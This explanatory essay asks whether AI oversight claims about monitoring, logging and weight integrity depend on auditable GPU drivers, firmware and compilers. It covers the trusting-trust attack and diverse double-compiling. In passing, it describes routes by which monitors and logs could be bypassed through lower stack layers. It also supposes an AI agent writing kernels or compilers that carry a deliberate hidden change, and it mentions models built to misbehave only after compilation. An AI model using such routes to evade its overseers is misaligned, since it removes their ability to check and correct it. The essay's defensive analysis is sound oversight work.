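# Does trustworthy AI oversight require auditable drivers, firmware and compilers?

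## The layers beneath an AI system and what oversight asks of them

AI oversight means checking what an AI system does from outside the system and stepping in when something goes wrong. The overseer may be a safety team inside the company that runs the system, a customer, an independent evaluator or a government. Most overseers rely on the same few tools. A monitor reads the system's outputs or internal calculations as they happen, and a log keeps a record for later. A check on the weights (the billions of numbers that training produces and that distinguish one model from another) is supposed to confirm that the model in use is the one somebody tested.

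These tools are software, and they run on the same kind of machine as the AI system, often the same one. The layers beneath them are compilers, which turn human-readable source code into code a machine can run, drivers and firmware, which operate the hardware, and the chips themselves. A handful of companies make this stack, and outsiders can inspect some of it but far from all. How much that matters depends on what the overseer wants to claim and who might want to undermine that claim.

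### One request, down the stack and back

Suppose a company serves a language model from a server with eight GPUs. The GPU is the most common kind of accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is another. The company runs a monitor that reads every reply before it reaches the user, keeps a log of requests and replies, and checks the weight file. A user asks for a summary of a contract.

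The company's serving software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words, each with a number) and passes the numbers to the framework, most often PyTorch, which represents the model as a long series of operations on the weights. A dishonest change at this level could load a different set of weights or drop a request from the log, and every layer below would keep working normally.

A model compiler turns a model's operations into fast code for one kind of chip. It merges and reorders them, usually before any request arrives. It could change what the model computes without changing the model's source code or weight file.

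The result is a sequence of calls to GPU programs, each doing one job, such as multiplying two large matrices. Programmers call these programs kernels, but that word also means the core of an operating system. Some come from the model compiler and many from the chip maker's libraries. A GPU program reads and writes the GPU's memory, so a bad one could return false results or copy data where it doesn't belong.

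The driver is the software through which the operating system controls the GPU. It reserves memory, copies weights and tokens to the GPU, and submits the programs the GPU runs. It could run an unrecorded job or copy data other than what the framework specified.

The GPU contains several small processors that run their own software, called GPU firmware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) maps the security design of NVIDIA's H100. It describes a Foundation Security Processor, which starts early and checks the signatures on firmware that loads after it; a GPU System Processor (GSP), which sets up and manages the rest of the GPU; and a security processor called SEC2. Corrupt firmware could misreport to the driver what the GPU is holding or running.

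The management controller, a small computer on the server board, is separate from this path. It can control the server even when the main processor is off, and administrators use it to restart machines and update firmware remotely. Gu and colleagues list it as one route through which an attacker might reach a GPU's configuration. A change made this way may leave no trace in the operating system's logs.

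The last layer is the chip, which does the multiplying. A faulty chip can return wrong numbers, and its maker could in principle build a hidden circuit into it.

The driver then copies the result out of GPU memory and passes it back up to the framework, which uses it to choose the next token. The whole trip repeats for each token, so a summary of 300 tokens takes roughly 300 trips. When the reply is finished, the monitor reads it, the system adds a log entry, and the user receives the text.

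### Three claims

The overseer of this server would like to make three claims, and they rest on different parts of the stack.

The monitoring claim is that what the overseer sees is what the AI system did. If a compiler fault makes the model write a worse summary, the claim still holds, because the monitor receives the same summary that is sent out. The claim fails if a reply, or an action such as a command to another computer, can bypass the monitor. For a monitor of text, the claim therefore depends mostly on the serving software and on the operating system, drivers and management controller, which control the routes out of the machine. It also depends on lower layers in two common cases. Some monitors use the model's intermediate calculations, which they can only get from GPU memory through GPU programs, the driver and firmware. Others are themselves language models, so their verdicts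 depend on a compiler and a chip, quite possibly the same ones used to produce the replies they judge.

The logging claim is that the record is complete and that nobody has altered it. Whether someone could alter it depends on who controls the host machine and its storage, and hardly at all on the model compiler. Completeness is harder to establish because the serving software logs only the requests it handles, not work that other programs send to the GPU. All of that work passes through the driver and the firmware, so a claim that the log covers everything the GPUs did depends on those two layers, even if the log itself has no errors.

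The weight-integrity claim is that the weights in use are the ones that were tested. The company checks this by computing a hash of the weight file, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. But before the chip uses the weights, the framework reads the file and may convert the numbers to a smaller format, the compiler may rearrange them, and the driver copies them into GPU memory, where they can stay for days. A matching hash is therefore good evidence only that the file on disk is unchanged.

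Security engineers call everything that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold the trusted computing base. "Trusted" here means relied upon, whether or not anyone has a good reason for relying on it. Each guarantee has its own trusted computing base, so one server has several, and a layer can belong to one but not another. A trusted computing base can also include unexpected components. For example, NVIDIA's H100 GPU has a confidential-computing mode, which is meant to protect data and code from the machine's operator. Gu and colleagues point out that this mode's trusted computing base includes a virtual machine on the CPU, because that virtual machine holds the sensitive data first and has full rights to configure the GPU. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine defeats the GPU's protections without having to attack the GPU itself.

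Keeping the weights secret is separate from the three claims. Copying the weights doesn't change the monitor, the log or the weights in service, so all three claims can hold even if the model leaks. Even a perfectly secret model can be the wrong one. People confuse secrecy with integrity partly because confidential computing promises both. Secrecy can also hinder oversight. The H100's protected mode blocks the host from reading the protected part of GPU memory, so neither a prying administrator nor an inspection tool that the overseer runs on the host can read it.

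### Published, auditable, measured

Oversight needs finer distinctions than the usual one between open and closed software. Code is published when anyone can read its source. It is auditable when someone independent of the maker can inspect it, in public or in confidence, and confirm that the inspected code is what runs. It is measured when a machine computes its hash and somebody compares the hash with a reference value.

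NVIDIA's kernel driver, the part of the driver that runs with full privileges inside the operating system, can be hard to audit even when its source is published. NVIDIA describes its open version as "source-published" and posts the source with every release, but the installer includes modules that NVIDIA has already compiled. Users can compile the source themselves instead, so an overseer inspecting someone else's server has to establish which modules are loaded. The overseer also has to trust the compiler, since a compiler can carry a hidden change that survives a rebuild from clean source (the trusting-trust attack). In its notes for an earlier release, 530, copied on SourceForge, NVIDIA explains that it shares this code base with its proprietary drivers and applies "various processing" to produce the public text, so outsiders read a derived version of the code its engineers work on.

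Measurement is weaker in a different way, because it can check which firmware is present but not what that firmware does. An H100 can produce a signed report on its own state, a form of attestation, with 64 records that each hold a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware. Verification software compares the hashes with a list of allowed values from NVIDIA. A match is useful because it rules out firmware that NVIDIA never listed.

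The study by Gu and colleagues is also a fair test of how far skilled outsiders can get when code is only partly open. They instrumented the published kernel modules and substituted modified libraries to observe the closed parts indirectly. They found six kinds of data path between the protected virtual machine and the GPU, and could assess five. The sixth is used by ordinary programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs. They had to mark its secrecy and integrity as unknown because the CUDA runtime and user-mode driver are closed. They also could not determine which internal processor produces the attestation report, because NVIDIA named one in a talk and another in its patents, though they add that this makes no difference to security because both are inside the trusted boundary. Finally, they counted 1,042 control-register fields that still returned values to the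 host in protected mode, most of which have no public documentation.

### What is open at the end of 2026

NVIDIA has published its kernel driver but kept the machine-specific layers above and below it closed. It supports Blackwell and later chips only with the open kernel modules, and confidential computing also requires them. But the user-space half of the driver is identical whether one installs the open or the proprietary modules, so publishing the modules did not open it.

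Much of the old driver has also moved onto the GPU. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* includes a note in which NVIDIA says it splits its proprietary driver between the host processor and the GSP. NVIDIA signs the GSP portion and ships it as a binary. Kernel modules, firmware and user-space libraries must come from the same release, as NVIDIA warned when it first published the modules. Users therefore can't pair a reviewed kernel driver with libraries from a later release, so each release needs a new review.

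The final code generator is closed too. A GPU program for NVIDIA hardware first becomes PTX, a documented intermediate language, and then SASS, the instructions the chip executes. The step to PTX is open because NVIDIA contributed the necessary code to LLVM, an open-source compiler project, according to NVIDIA's *CUDA LLVM Compiler*. A tool called ptxas then translates PTX to SASS. *PTXAS v13.0*, a set of unofficial reverse-engineering notes, describes it as a 37.7-megabyte proprietary binary. A newer route also has a closed final step. It uses NVIDIA's *CUDA Tile IR*, an open intermediate language with public tests, which either a tool from NVIDIA's CUDA Toolkit or the driver translates for the chip.

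Reading the output of that last step is possible but laborious. Wan, Tan and Tian (2026) call SASS "largely undocumented" in *NVLift*. They worked out the meaning of 47 instructions for Turing, an older generation of chips, partly by running single instructions in a debugger and watching which registers changed. Those 47 account for 88.39% of the instructions in popular CUDA libraries. They used these to translate 11 GPU programs into a form that standard analysis tools accept, and verified that 5 of the translations were correct. Auditors of ordinary processor code have had better tools for decades. PTX is not a reliable substitute for SASS, because developers may leave it out of the files they ship, and if they include it, the driver may recompile it on the server.

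AMD has opened more of its software. Its ROCm platform, the counterpart of CUDA, is open source, and AMD's *ROCm 10.0* announces a 2026 release built end to end on a public build system. The code generator is also public, and AMD develops it inside LLVM. Phoronix's *AMD GFX9.4.4 CDNA Firmware Published, More GFX950 Changes Point To Being MI350* counted 77 proposed LLVM changes for a single forthcoming chip design.

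AMD advertises ROCm as having "no proprietary black boxes". That may be true of ROCm, but ROCm doesn't include the firmware beneath it. A licence notice that Debian reproduces for AMD's GPU firmware files permits copying "in binary form only" and forbids reverse engineering. AMD still distributes firmware for its current MI350P accelerator as a download under an end-user licence. It has published a 54-page description of one piece of its firmware, which schedules work on the GPU. The source code was to follow after a legal review, according to Phoronix's *AMD Publishes Micro Engine Scheduler "MES" Firmware Documentation*.

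OpenXLA correctly describes XLA, the model compiler that Google's TPUs use, as open source, but the public version lacks the part that generates TPU code. In GitHub's *How to build for TPU*, a developer who asked how to compile that part learned that it is "non-OSS" and that users get it as a finished binary, libtpu. This library handles compilation, communication between chips and execution. PyPI's *libtpu* download page lists seven installation files for version 0.0.52, each with a hash, but no source files and no record of where or how Google built them. Anyone can use the hashes to confirm that they have the same file as everyone else, but they can confirm little else about it.

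In November 2025 SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, was urging Google to open the TPU compiler and runtime. Google's next planned release was TorchTPU, which lets PyTorch treat a TPU as a native device. In *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) expected it to become open source in mid-October. That would open a layer near the top of the stack, with XLA still doing the compiling underneath.

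| Layer | NVIDIA | AMD | Google TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler, upper part | Published as far as PTX and Tile IR | Published | Published (XLA) |
| Final code generator | Closed | Published | Closed (in libtpu) |
| Runtime and libraries | Mostly closed | Published | Closed (in libtpu) |
| Kernel driver | Published | Published | No public source known |
| Firmware | Closed; signed and measured on the H100 | Closed; one part documented | No public source known |
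| Chip design | Closed | Closed | Closed |

"Published" in the table says nothing about whether a particular server runs the published code.

### Four parties who might defeat oversight

Security researchers often classify attackers by the access they have. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on AI systems, uses four levels of increasing access: remote use of a service, privileged control of its software, the ability to observe its hardware from within, and physical possession. For oversight, it also helps to ask who the attacker is, because the same closed component can be harmless if one party is the attacker but make oversight fail if another is. GPU firmware that is closed, signed and measured is a good test case.

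An outside intruder usually starts with remote access and tries to gain more privileges. Signed firmware makes this harder because the GPU should refuse code without the maker's signature, even from someone who has taken over the operating system. If the source is secret, honest reviewers cannot check it for flaws that would let an intruder past the signature check, but an overseer who trusts the maker to find and fix such flaws can accept this.

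An operator with reason to deceive the overseer is in a much stronger position. For example, a company may have promised a regulator to run only a tested model but want to run another. It owns the server, holds every password and has physical access to the hardware. NVIDIA's protected mode is designed to withstand a hostile host that controls the boot software, can reinstall GPU firmware and can swap one GPU for another, but not attacks that open the chip package. However, its purpose is to protect a cloud customer's workload from the cloud's owner. When an AI company owns both the machine and the workload, this mode protects the company's secrets from the overseer. The overseer needs evidence the operator cannot forge. A hash signed by the hardware can provide it, whether or not the software is closed source, as long as the hash covers the software that matters and the chip maker is honest.

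That evidence is of very little use if the supplier has been subverted, whether by an intruder in its build system, a disloyal employee or a government making demands. The altered firmware carries a genuine signature, and its hash matches because the supplier also publishes the list of correct hashes. Only inspection by someone other than the supplier, or comparison with a machine that does not share the suspect part, has much chance of exposing the change.

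The supplier and operator can also be the same company. When a customer rents a TPU from Google, Google supplies the chip and compiler and runs the data center. Google now also sells TPUs outright, and Ibarra and colleagues put Anthropic's commitment at more than a million TPUs, around 400,000 of them bought and 600,000 rented. For the purchased chips, at least, the supplier and owner are separate firms, and the owner has its own reasons to check the supplier's work.

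The AI system itself is the newest party, and it is missing from Banerjee and colleagues' list of trust entities, which runs from chip manufacturers to the people who type in queries. A model can act only through the tools, passwords and tasks people give it, but those tasks now include work on the lower layers. AMD ships ROCm 10.0 with Hyperloom, a system in which AI agents repeatedly measure how a model runs, rewrite GPU programs to make it faster and test the result, without an engineer directing each round. If a model tunes the GPU programs that it or its monitor will run on, the system under oversight has written part of the trusted computing base. Closed vendor firmware is probably the smaller worry in that case. Even if the GPU programs are in a public repository, the overseer still has to make sure that somebody reads them.

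## Hidden changes in compilers and how diverse double-compiling finds them

Reading the source code of a monitor, a driver or a GPU program doesn't show whether the compiler added anything when it turned that source into an executable, the file of machine instructions that the computer runs. Compiling the source again doesn't rule out such additions, because the reviewer's compiler is also an executable, made by an earlier compiler that could have added something to it.

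### From Multics to Thompson's lecture

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted to know whether it could safely use Multics, a large shared operating system, at the Pentagon. Karger and Schell (1974) evaluated it and paid special attention in *Multics Security Evaluation* to trap doors, hidden changes that let an intruder back in later. An intruder can put a trap door straight into an executable, where nobody reading the source will see it, but it disappears when somebody recompiles the system. A trap door in the compiler can survive recompilation. Most of the Multics core was written in PL/I, as was the PL/I compiler, so an altered compiler could reinsert its trap door whenever somebody used it to compile a new copy of itself.

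The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell, the Multics supplier, to deliver source code so that the Air Force could recompile the system. A corrupted compiler would have defeated that precaution. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) recall planting a harmless, ordinary trap door on the development machine at MIT to see whether anyone would catch it. Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon. A security audit at General Motors exposed the trap door about a year after their original report, when it returned an odd error.

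Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, read the Air Force report and built the compiler version. He described it, now known as the trusting-trust attack, in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). His altered C compiler did two things its source code did not call for. When it compiled the Unix login program, it produced one that also accepted a password Thompson knew. When it compiled the C compiler, it produced another altered compiler. Thompson then restored the clean source, leaving the change only in the compiler's executable.

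Cox (2023), in *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler*, obtained the original attack code from Thompson, counted 99 lines of code and a 20-line script, and dated it to June 1975 at the latest. Thompson had let another group at Bell Labs take a copy of the compiler, and accounts of what happened next differ. According to the most thorough later study of the attack, nobody detected it. Cox, after comparing several accounts, concludes that the group saw its compiler grow each time it compiled itself and eventually got back to a clean one. Thompson recalled in 2023 that the group broke the mechanism without finding out what it was. The compiler grew because a bug in Thompson's code added a stray null character in every generation.

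### Why clean source proves so little

Thompson explained the principle with a harmless case. C programmers write \v for the vertical tab, a character whose code number is 11. The compiler's author first writes 11 into the compiler's source, compiles it and installs the result. The author can then replace the 11 in the source with \v. This defines \v in terms of itself, but it works because the installed executable contains the number and copies it into every successor. The number 11 no longer appears in the source.

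A malicious change can persist in the same way. It has to be in the source for only one build, and after that each executable passes it to the next. Reading the executable would reveal the change in principle, but compilers are too large and change too often for anyone to compare their machine code with their source by hand. Thompson had also altered the disassembler, the tool people use to read machine code. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the change, because it acts only when the compiler compiles one or two particular programs. A corrupted compiler even passes the standard self-test, in which a compiler compiles itself repeatedly and the last two results are compared, because it reproduces itself faithfully.

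Thompson pointed out that he could have hidden a similar change in an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode instead of a compiler, and that such changes are harder to detect in lower-level code.

### What has happened to real build systems

Attackers have compromised compilers and build systems several times since, nearly always by simpler means.

In 2015 someone altered the installer for Xcode, Apple's tool for building iPhone apps, and put copies on the file-sharing service of Baidu, the Chinese internet company. Developers who used these copies unknowingly built apps that contained extra code. Antiy's *Analysis and Review of Xcode Unofficial Supply Chain Pollution Incident (XcodeGhost)* credits Tencent with the discovery and lists 692 affected apps by 20 September, including WeChat. Palo Alto Networks' *More Details on the XcodeGhost Malware and Affected iOS Apps* had reported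 more than 39 a few days earlier, and The Intercept (2015) reported at least 50 in the App Store. According to Palo Alto Networks, at least two had passed Apple's code review. Security Affairs' *Apple App Store suffers its first large-scale attack* reported that Apple told developers to rebuild their apps with the proper version of Xcode. Rebuilding would not have helped if XcodeGhost had been a trusting-trust attack on Apple's own compiler.

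W32/Induc, which antivirus companies identified in 2009, comes closer. It infected installations of Delphi, a programming tool for Windows, so that every program a developer compiled carried the virus and could infect another developer's copy of Delphi. Like Thompson's attack, it spread through compilation and left no trace in the developers' own source, but the description in course notes at NYU of Induc as "the same attack" slightly overstates the similarity. Induc altered a compiled library that Delphi adds to programs, and it spread when people ran infected programs. It did not depend on anyone rebuilding the Delphi compiler from clean source, and reinstalling a genuine Delphi removed it.

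In 2020, SolarWinds, which sells software for managing corporate networks, sent customers signed updates that contained a back door. Intruders had placed a program on the company's build server that replaced one source file with an altered copy during a build and restored the original afterwards. The compiler correctly compiled the altered file, and engineers who looked at the stored source saw nothing wrong. The security firm FireEye found the back door in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own network.

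In 2024, a trusted insider put a back door in two releases of xz Utils, a compression package in most Linux distributions. The insider, who used the name Jia Tan, had spent about two years earning a role as a maintainer. The back door was split between binary test files and a build script that was in the release archive but missing from the public repository. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it after noticing that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should.

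Of these five, only Thompson's compiler was a trusting-trust attack in the strict sense. The others called for different checks. Rebuilding the SolarWinds software on an independent machine would have revealed the attack by producing a different file. Rebuilding xz from the release archive would have reproduced the back door exactly, so the useful check there was to compare the archive with the repository. Cox thinks attackers have little need of Thompson's method while much easier routes stay open. That is fair for ordinary criminals, but an overseer who closes the easier routes must still guard against this one, and a subverted supplier is well placed to use it.

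### Wheeler's test

The programmer Henry Spencer suggested a countermeasure in a short online post in 1998. Wheeler (2009) turned it into a defined procedure, with proofs and trials, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. The procedure uses a second, unrelated compiler to show whether a compiler executable matches its source code.

Suppose an overseer has downloaded version 5 of a small compiler, and its makers report that they built it with version 4.

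| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| cA | The executable under test | The downloaded version 5 |
| sA | The source that supposedly produced it | Source of version 5 |
| cP | The parent, the compiler that supposedly built cA | The makers' executable of version 4 |
| sP | The parent's source | Source of version 4 |
| cT | The trusted compiler | An unrelated compiler from another maker |

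Write c(s, x) for the result of compiling source s with compiler x. The tester compiles twice:

- stage1 = c(sP, cT)
- stage2 = c(sA, stage1)

The test passes if stage2 and cA are identical, bit for bit. The tester never has to run cP.

The test works even though two different compilers will never produce identical files. Suppose version 4 has a rule for multiplying a number by eight. It emits an instruction that shifts the binary digits three places to the left, which has the same effect and runs faster. The trusted compiler has no such rule and emits an ordinary multiplication. Stage1 therefore contains ordinary multiplications and looks very different from the makers' version 4. But stage1 is still a working copy of version 4, because it was compiled from version 4's source, so it applies the same rule to the programs it compiles. When stage1 compiles the source of version 5, it emits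 shifts, as the makers' version 4 did when it built cA, and the two outputs match.

Now suppose the makers' version 4 contained a hidden change that inserted extra instructions into version 5. Those instructions are in cA. A compiler without the hidden change built stage1 from clean source, so stage2 lacks the extra instructions and the comparison with cA fails.

Many compilers build themselves, in which case sP and sA are the same source and the tester compiles it twice. Wheeler also advises repeating the makers' original build before starting the test. If that build doesn't reproduce cA, some setting or file is missing, and the test would fail for the same reason whether or not anyone had tampered with the compiler.

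Diverse double-compiling is practical because it only checks whether two executables are identical bit for bit, which anyone can do. Deciding whether two different executables behave alike is impossible in general and hard in most particular cases.

### Assumptions and proofs

"Trusted" here means only that the tester has good grounds to believe that cT contains nothing that would distort this one compilation. cT can be slow, buggy or even malicious in other respects, but it must handle every language feature that sP uses, including non-standard extensions. The parent compiler must be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, though cT need not be. The machine, operating system and comparison tool used for the test must also be trustworthy, as must the way the tester obtained the files. An operating system that runs one file and displays another would defeat the comparison,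 so Wheeler suggests shutting down a suspect system and reading the file directly from its storage.

Wheeler wrote the argument in first-order logic and had a theorem prover check it. The main proof is short:

1. cT translates sP accurately. (assumed)
2. An accurate translation of sP is a compiler that translates sA accurately. (assumed)
3. Stage1 is therefore a compiler that translates sA accurately.
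4. Stage2, which stage1 made from sA, therefore corresponds exactly to sA, meaning that it does nothing more, less or different from what sA specifies.
5. If cA is identical to stage2, cA corresponds exactly to sA as well.

A second proof covers false alarms. If the makers built cA as they described, using a deterministic parent compiler, cP, that matches its own source, then stage2 and cA must be equal. A third proof shows that cP does match its source if an accurate earlier compiler built it.

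A pass therefore establishes the match, given the assumptions, but a failure establishes only that at least one premise was false, and the cause could be a hidden change or a forgotten setting. The argument depends mostly on step 1, which logic cannot establish. Wheeler compares a pass under ordinary conditions to legal proof, which gets stronger as testers repeat the test with more unrelated compilers.

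### Trials on tcc, Lisp and GCC

The first trial tested tcc, a small C compiler, using GCC, the standard compiler on Linux, as cT. The files did not match, and Wheeler traced the difference to two unintentional faults. One was a bug in how tcc converted certain small numbers, which made it choose longer instructions than it needed. The other was that tcc never set two unused bytes when it stored some constants, so they held whatever was already in memory. After Wheeler worked around both faults, the compiler and its library were identical.

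Wheeler also tested whether the method could detect a corrupted compiler. He used two Lisp compilers written by the computer scientist Wolfgang Goerigk, one correct and one containing a trusting-trust attack. Both could reproduce themselves from the clean source, so both passed the ordinary self-test. The result of the double compilation matched the correct compiler but not the corrupted one. A listing of the differences led directly to code that looked for a login program, which a legitimate compiler has no reason to do.

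Wheeler tested the method at scale on GCC's C compiler, version 3.0.4, using Intel's icc as cT. The first attempt failed here too, and finding out why took a long time. GCC's build procedure was supposed to rebuild everything at each stage but skipped one library, so the finished compiler contained code generated by two different compilers. GCC also stored the name of the build directory. Once Wheeler corrected the procedure and matched the directory, the results were identical.

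That trial showed that the method can handle an industrial compiler, but it did not show that the GCC people were using was free of hidden changes. Wheeler and a colleague had first tried to test the copy that came with Fedora, a Linux distribution, but gave up because Fedora had not kept enough information to repeat its own build. Wheeler built the version that passed specifically for the test. The trial excluded three newer versions because icc could not easily compile them.

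In *Improving Trust in Software through Diverse Double-Compiling and Reproducible Builds*, Skrimstad (2018) planted a self-reproducing change in the compiler for Google's Go language and then applied the method to it. Using three starting compilers instead of two made it possible to identify the corrupt one, because its result differed from the other two. Christensen's *Diverse Double-Compiling in a CI/CD environment*, a master's project at KTH in Stockholm, automated the procedure so it can run as part of an ordinary release process, and published a version of tcc built that way. These are useful steps, but few compilers have been tested so far, and two of the tests were of tcc.

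### A pass still leaves the source to read

If a compiler passes the test, its source code accurately describes its executable, so a reviewer can work from the source code, which programmers read every day, and ignore the machine code. The source code may still describe something harmful. In 2016, developers discovered that an update to Microsoft's Visual Studio was adding calls to the programs it compiled in order to collect usage data. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives this as an example of what the test would typically miss.

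That reading has to cover every version. A malicious change could appear in the source of one release, pass into the executables, and be gone from the source of the next release. Wheeler proposes repeating the test on each release before anyone compiles with it, or at least at unpredictable intervals. Reviewers also have to watch for malicious code written to look innocent. In 2003 an unknown person tried to add two lines to the Linux kernel that used a single equals sign, which sets a value, where a reader would expect a double equals sign, which compares two values. The project's change-tracking tools flagged a discrepancy, and the developers then saw what the lines did.

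### The defender chooses last

To survive the test, an attacker has to corrupt cT as well, with exactly the same effect on the compiler under test, because any difference would show up in the comparison. The attacker also has to do this in advance, usually without knowing which compiler the defender will pick, and the defender may not have decided yet. Wheeler suggests widening the choice by using an old compiler that predates the suspect one, using a different processor and operating system, or writing a private compiler for the test and keeping it secret until then. An attacker may have to corrupt dozens of compilers while the defender has to keep only one clean, which reverses the usual situation in computer security, where the defender must protect everything and the attacker needs one gap.

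The advantage depends on having several separate compilers to choose from, and there are now fewer of them. Wheeler used Intel's icc as the trusted compiler when he checked GCC, but Intel has since retired it. Its replacement uses LLVM, the same open-source base as Clang and AMD's GPU compiler, so two compilers with different names may share most of their code.

Chips are much harder to test. Wheeler thinks the method could apply to them in theory, but there is no good equivalent of comparing two files. Real chips have small defects, so even two untampered copies differ, and a comparison sensitive enough to find a tiny malicious circuit would raise constant false alarms. Researchers at the University of Michigan have demonstrated a malicious addition as small as one gate, the basic element of a logic circuit. Testing one chip also doesn't show that the next one is clean, whereas one file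 hash can be used to check every copy of a program. The tester would need to know what the chip should look like, but chip designers buy blocks of circuitry under contracts that often forbid them to see the details, and factories adjust layouts without telling them. Wheeler sees some hope in an X-ray technique from 2019 that may be able to image a whole chip without damaging it.

### Reproducible builds and starting from almost nothing

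Diverse double-compiling works only if a build produces the same file each time. Many builds don't, because compilers and packaging tools put the time, the directory or the user's name into their output. When Cox reran Thompson's compiler, two otherwise identical copies differed because each contained the name of its source file. A reproducible build removes such differences, so anyone can rebuild a program and compare the files.

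Comparing rebuilds from different machines would catch tampering like that in the SolarWinds attack, where one build machine is corrupt and others are not. It would miss a trusting-trust attack, because everyone who rebuilds with the same corrupted compiler gets the same corrupted file. Diverse double-compiling uses a second compiler to provide the evidence needed to detect that attack.

Another approach avoids inherited compilers altogether. *Bootstrapping a C compiler* (Fisher, 2018) sketches how to start with a handwritten program that only turns typed hexadecimal digits into binary and is small enough for a person to check every byte. That program is used to make a slightly better tool, which is used to make another, and so on up to a full C compiler.

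People have now built such chains. In 2023 the developers of GNU Guix, a Linux distribution, announced that they could build their packages from a starting program of 357 bytes, although they still needed some larger ready-made tools to run the process. Their chain includes GNU Mes, a small interpreter and C compiler, which Wheeler also names as a real-world use of double compilation. The Go team builds each version of its compiler with an earlier version, back to Go 1.4, which is written in C. Cox argues that this leaves no place for a change that exists only in an executable, because the Go compiler never has to build itself. The argument assumes a sound C compiler, but anyone can repeat the build with a different one and compare the results. In 2023 the team showed that outsiders could reproduce Ubuntu's copy of the Go tools without using Ubuntu.

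As of the end of 2026, the techniques work and a few projects use them thoroughly. Debian runs a public service that rebuilds its official packages and reports which ones match. Full bootstrapping is rarer. A Hacker News commenter praising one fully bootstrapped distribution, no later than November 2025, listed half a dozen related projects and regretted that very few operating systems had adopted the approach. This is only one enthusiast's impression, but it fits the small number of examples that people cite.

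### What stops the test on accelerator compilers

Wheeler's test requires the compiler's source code (sA), so outsiders cannot run it on closed code generators such as NVIDIA's ptxas and the TPU compiler in Google's libtpu. An outside body could run the test under a confidentiality agreement and publish hashes of the executables that passed, an arrangement Wheeler considered for proprietary software. Everyone else would then know that the executable matched its source code, but they still could not inspect that source code.

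The lack of a rival production compiler for the same step as NVIDIA's is a much less serious obstacle than it looks, because the trusted compiler never has to produce GPU code. It only has to compile the parent, which for ptxas is whatever ordinary compiler NVIDIA used to build it. ptxas runs on a normal processor and is almost certainly a C or C++ program. If NVIDIA built it with GCC or Clang, then the parent's source code, sP, is already public, and several existing compilers could serve as the trusted compiler, cT.

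ptxas emits GPU instructions and does not compile its own source, so a trusting-trust attack could not use it to reinsert a change into later versions. A hidden change in ptxas would have to come from NVIDIA's source, from tampering with the finished file, or from the C++ compiler that built it. The C++ compiler deserves more attention from overseers than it usually gets, because it also built the serving software, the logging software and the tool that computes hashes of weight files. If it were corrupted, it could undermine the monitoring, logging and weight-integrity claims together. A corrupted GPU compiler can affect only what runs on the GPU, but that includes any monitor that is itself a model.

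AMD's open compiler is the best candidate for a trial. It is based on LLVM, which GCC can compile, and AMD's public build system should supply many of the settings that Wheeler could not get from Fedora. Nobody appears to have published such a test. It would be a large job because LLVM is far bigger than the C compiler Wheeler tested. Modern C++ is also too complicated for a tiny hand-checked compiler to handle directly, so a tester who started with one would have to build a series of older compilers first.

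Getting the same compiler executable twice is a familiar problem with known solutions, but getting the same GPU program twice from that compiler can be harder. Many model compilers try several versions of a calculation on the actual chip, time them and keep the fastest, so small differences in timing can change which version they keep. An overseer who wants to confirm that the GPU code in use came from the reviewed source needs a record of those choices so that a second build can repeat them. If NVIDIA's driver recompiles the code on the server, that also happens after the developer's own checks. Even a compiler that exactly matches its source can change a model's results if that source contains an error.

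### Compilers that AI systems write

A shortage of independent compilers is now easier to fix. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described a C compiler of about 100,000 lines that a team of 16 Claude agents had written in Rust for roughly $20,000. It could compile the Linux kernel, though it still relied on GCC for some parts. A compiler like this may be too slow or incomplete for everyday use, but a trusted compiler has to compile only one program and can take all night to do it. Wheeler advises choosing the trusted compiler late and in secret, and a defender could do this by commissioning a new one for each test.

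Whether a new compiler written by an AI system counts as independent depends on whom the overseer suspects. It is a good check against an intruder who corrupted GCC years ago, provided that no copy of GCC inserted a change into it while it was being built, but a poor check against the AI system that wrote it. Wheeler discusses an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which programmers working separately from one specification made mistakes on the same inputs more often than expected by chance. He replies that this hardly matters for his test, because two authors will not insert the same self-reproducing change by accident. The reply is sound for separate authors. If one model writes both the compiler under test and the compiler that checks it, the same deliberate change could be in both, and the test would miss it because the files would match.

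Diverse double-compiling also doesn't protect against anything AI agents add to the source itself, because it only confirms that the executable matches the source, including the addition. If another copy of the same model reviews that source, the overseer is again relying on the model it is supposed to oversee.

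## How model compilers and chips alter what a model computes

Even an untampered model compiler that exactly matches its published source code can change a model's answers. Computers round most of the numbers they calculate, so a compiler that rearranges a calculation to speed it up also changes where the rounding happens. The effect is usually too small to notice, but researchers have built models that behave well before compilation and badly after it. In 2025, a compiler bug degraded some of Anthropic's Claude models for more than a week.

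### Why the order of additions matters

Accelerators do nearly all of a model's arithmetic in floating point, a format that stores a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the decimal point. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* illustrates this with a format that keeps three decimal digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, which the format rounds to 1250.

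The rounding error depends on the order in which numbers are added. In the same three-digit format, adding 4 to 1000 gives 1004, which rounds back to 1000, and adding a second 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1000 gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. The second result is closer to the exact answer of 1008, but both follow the rules of the format.

Real formats keep more digits than this. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits, and bf16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, keeps two or three. But a model may add thousands of products to get a single number. An accelerator has thousands of arithmetic units, so it splits each sum into pieces and combines the partial results. How it splits them depends on the chip and on the program running on it.

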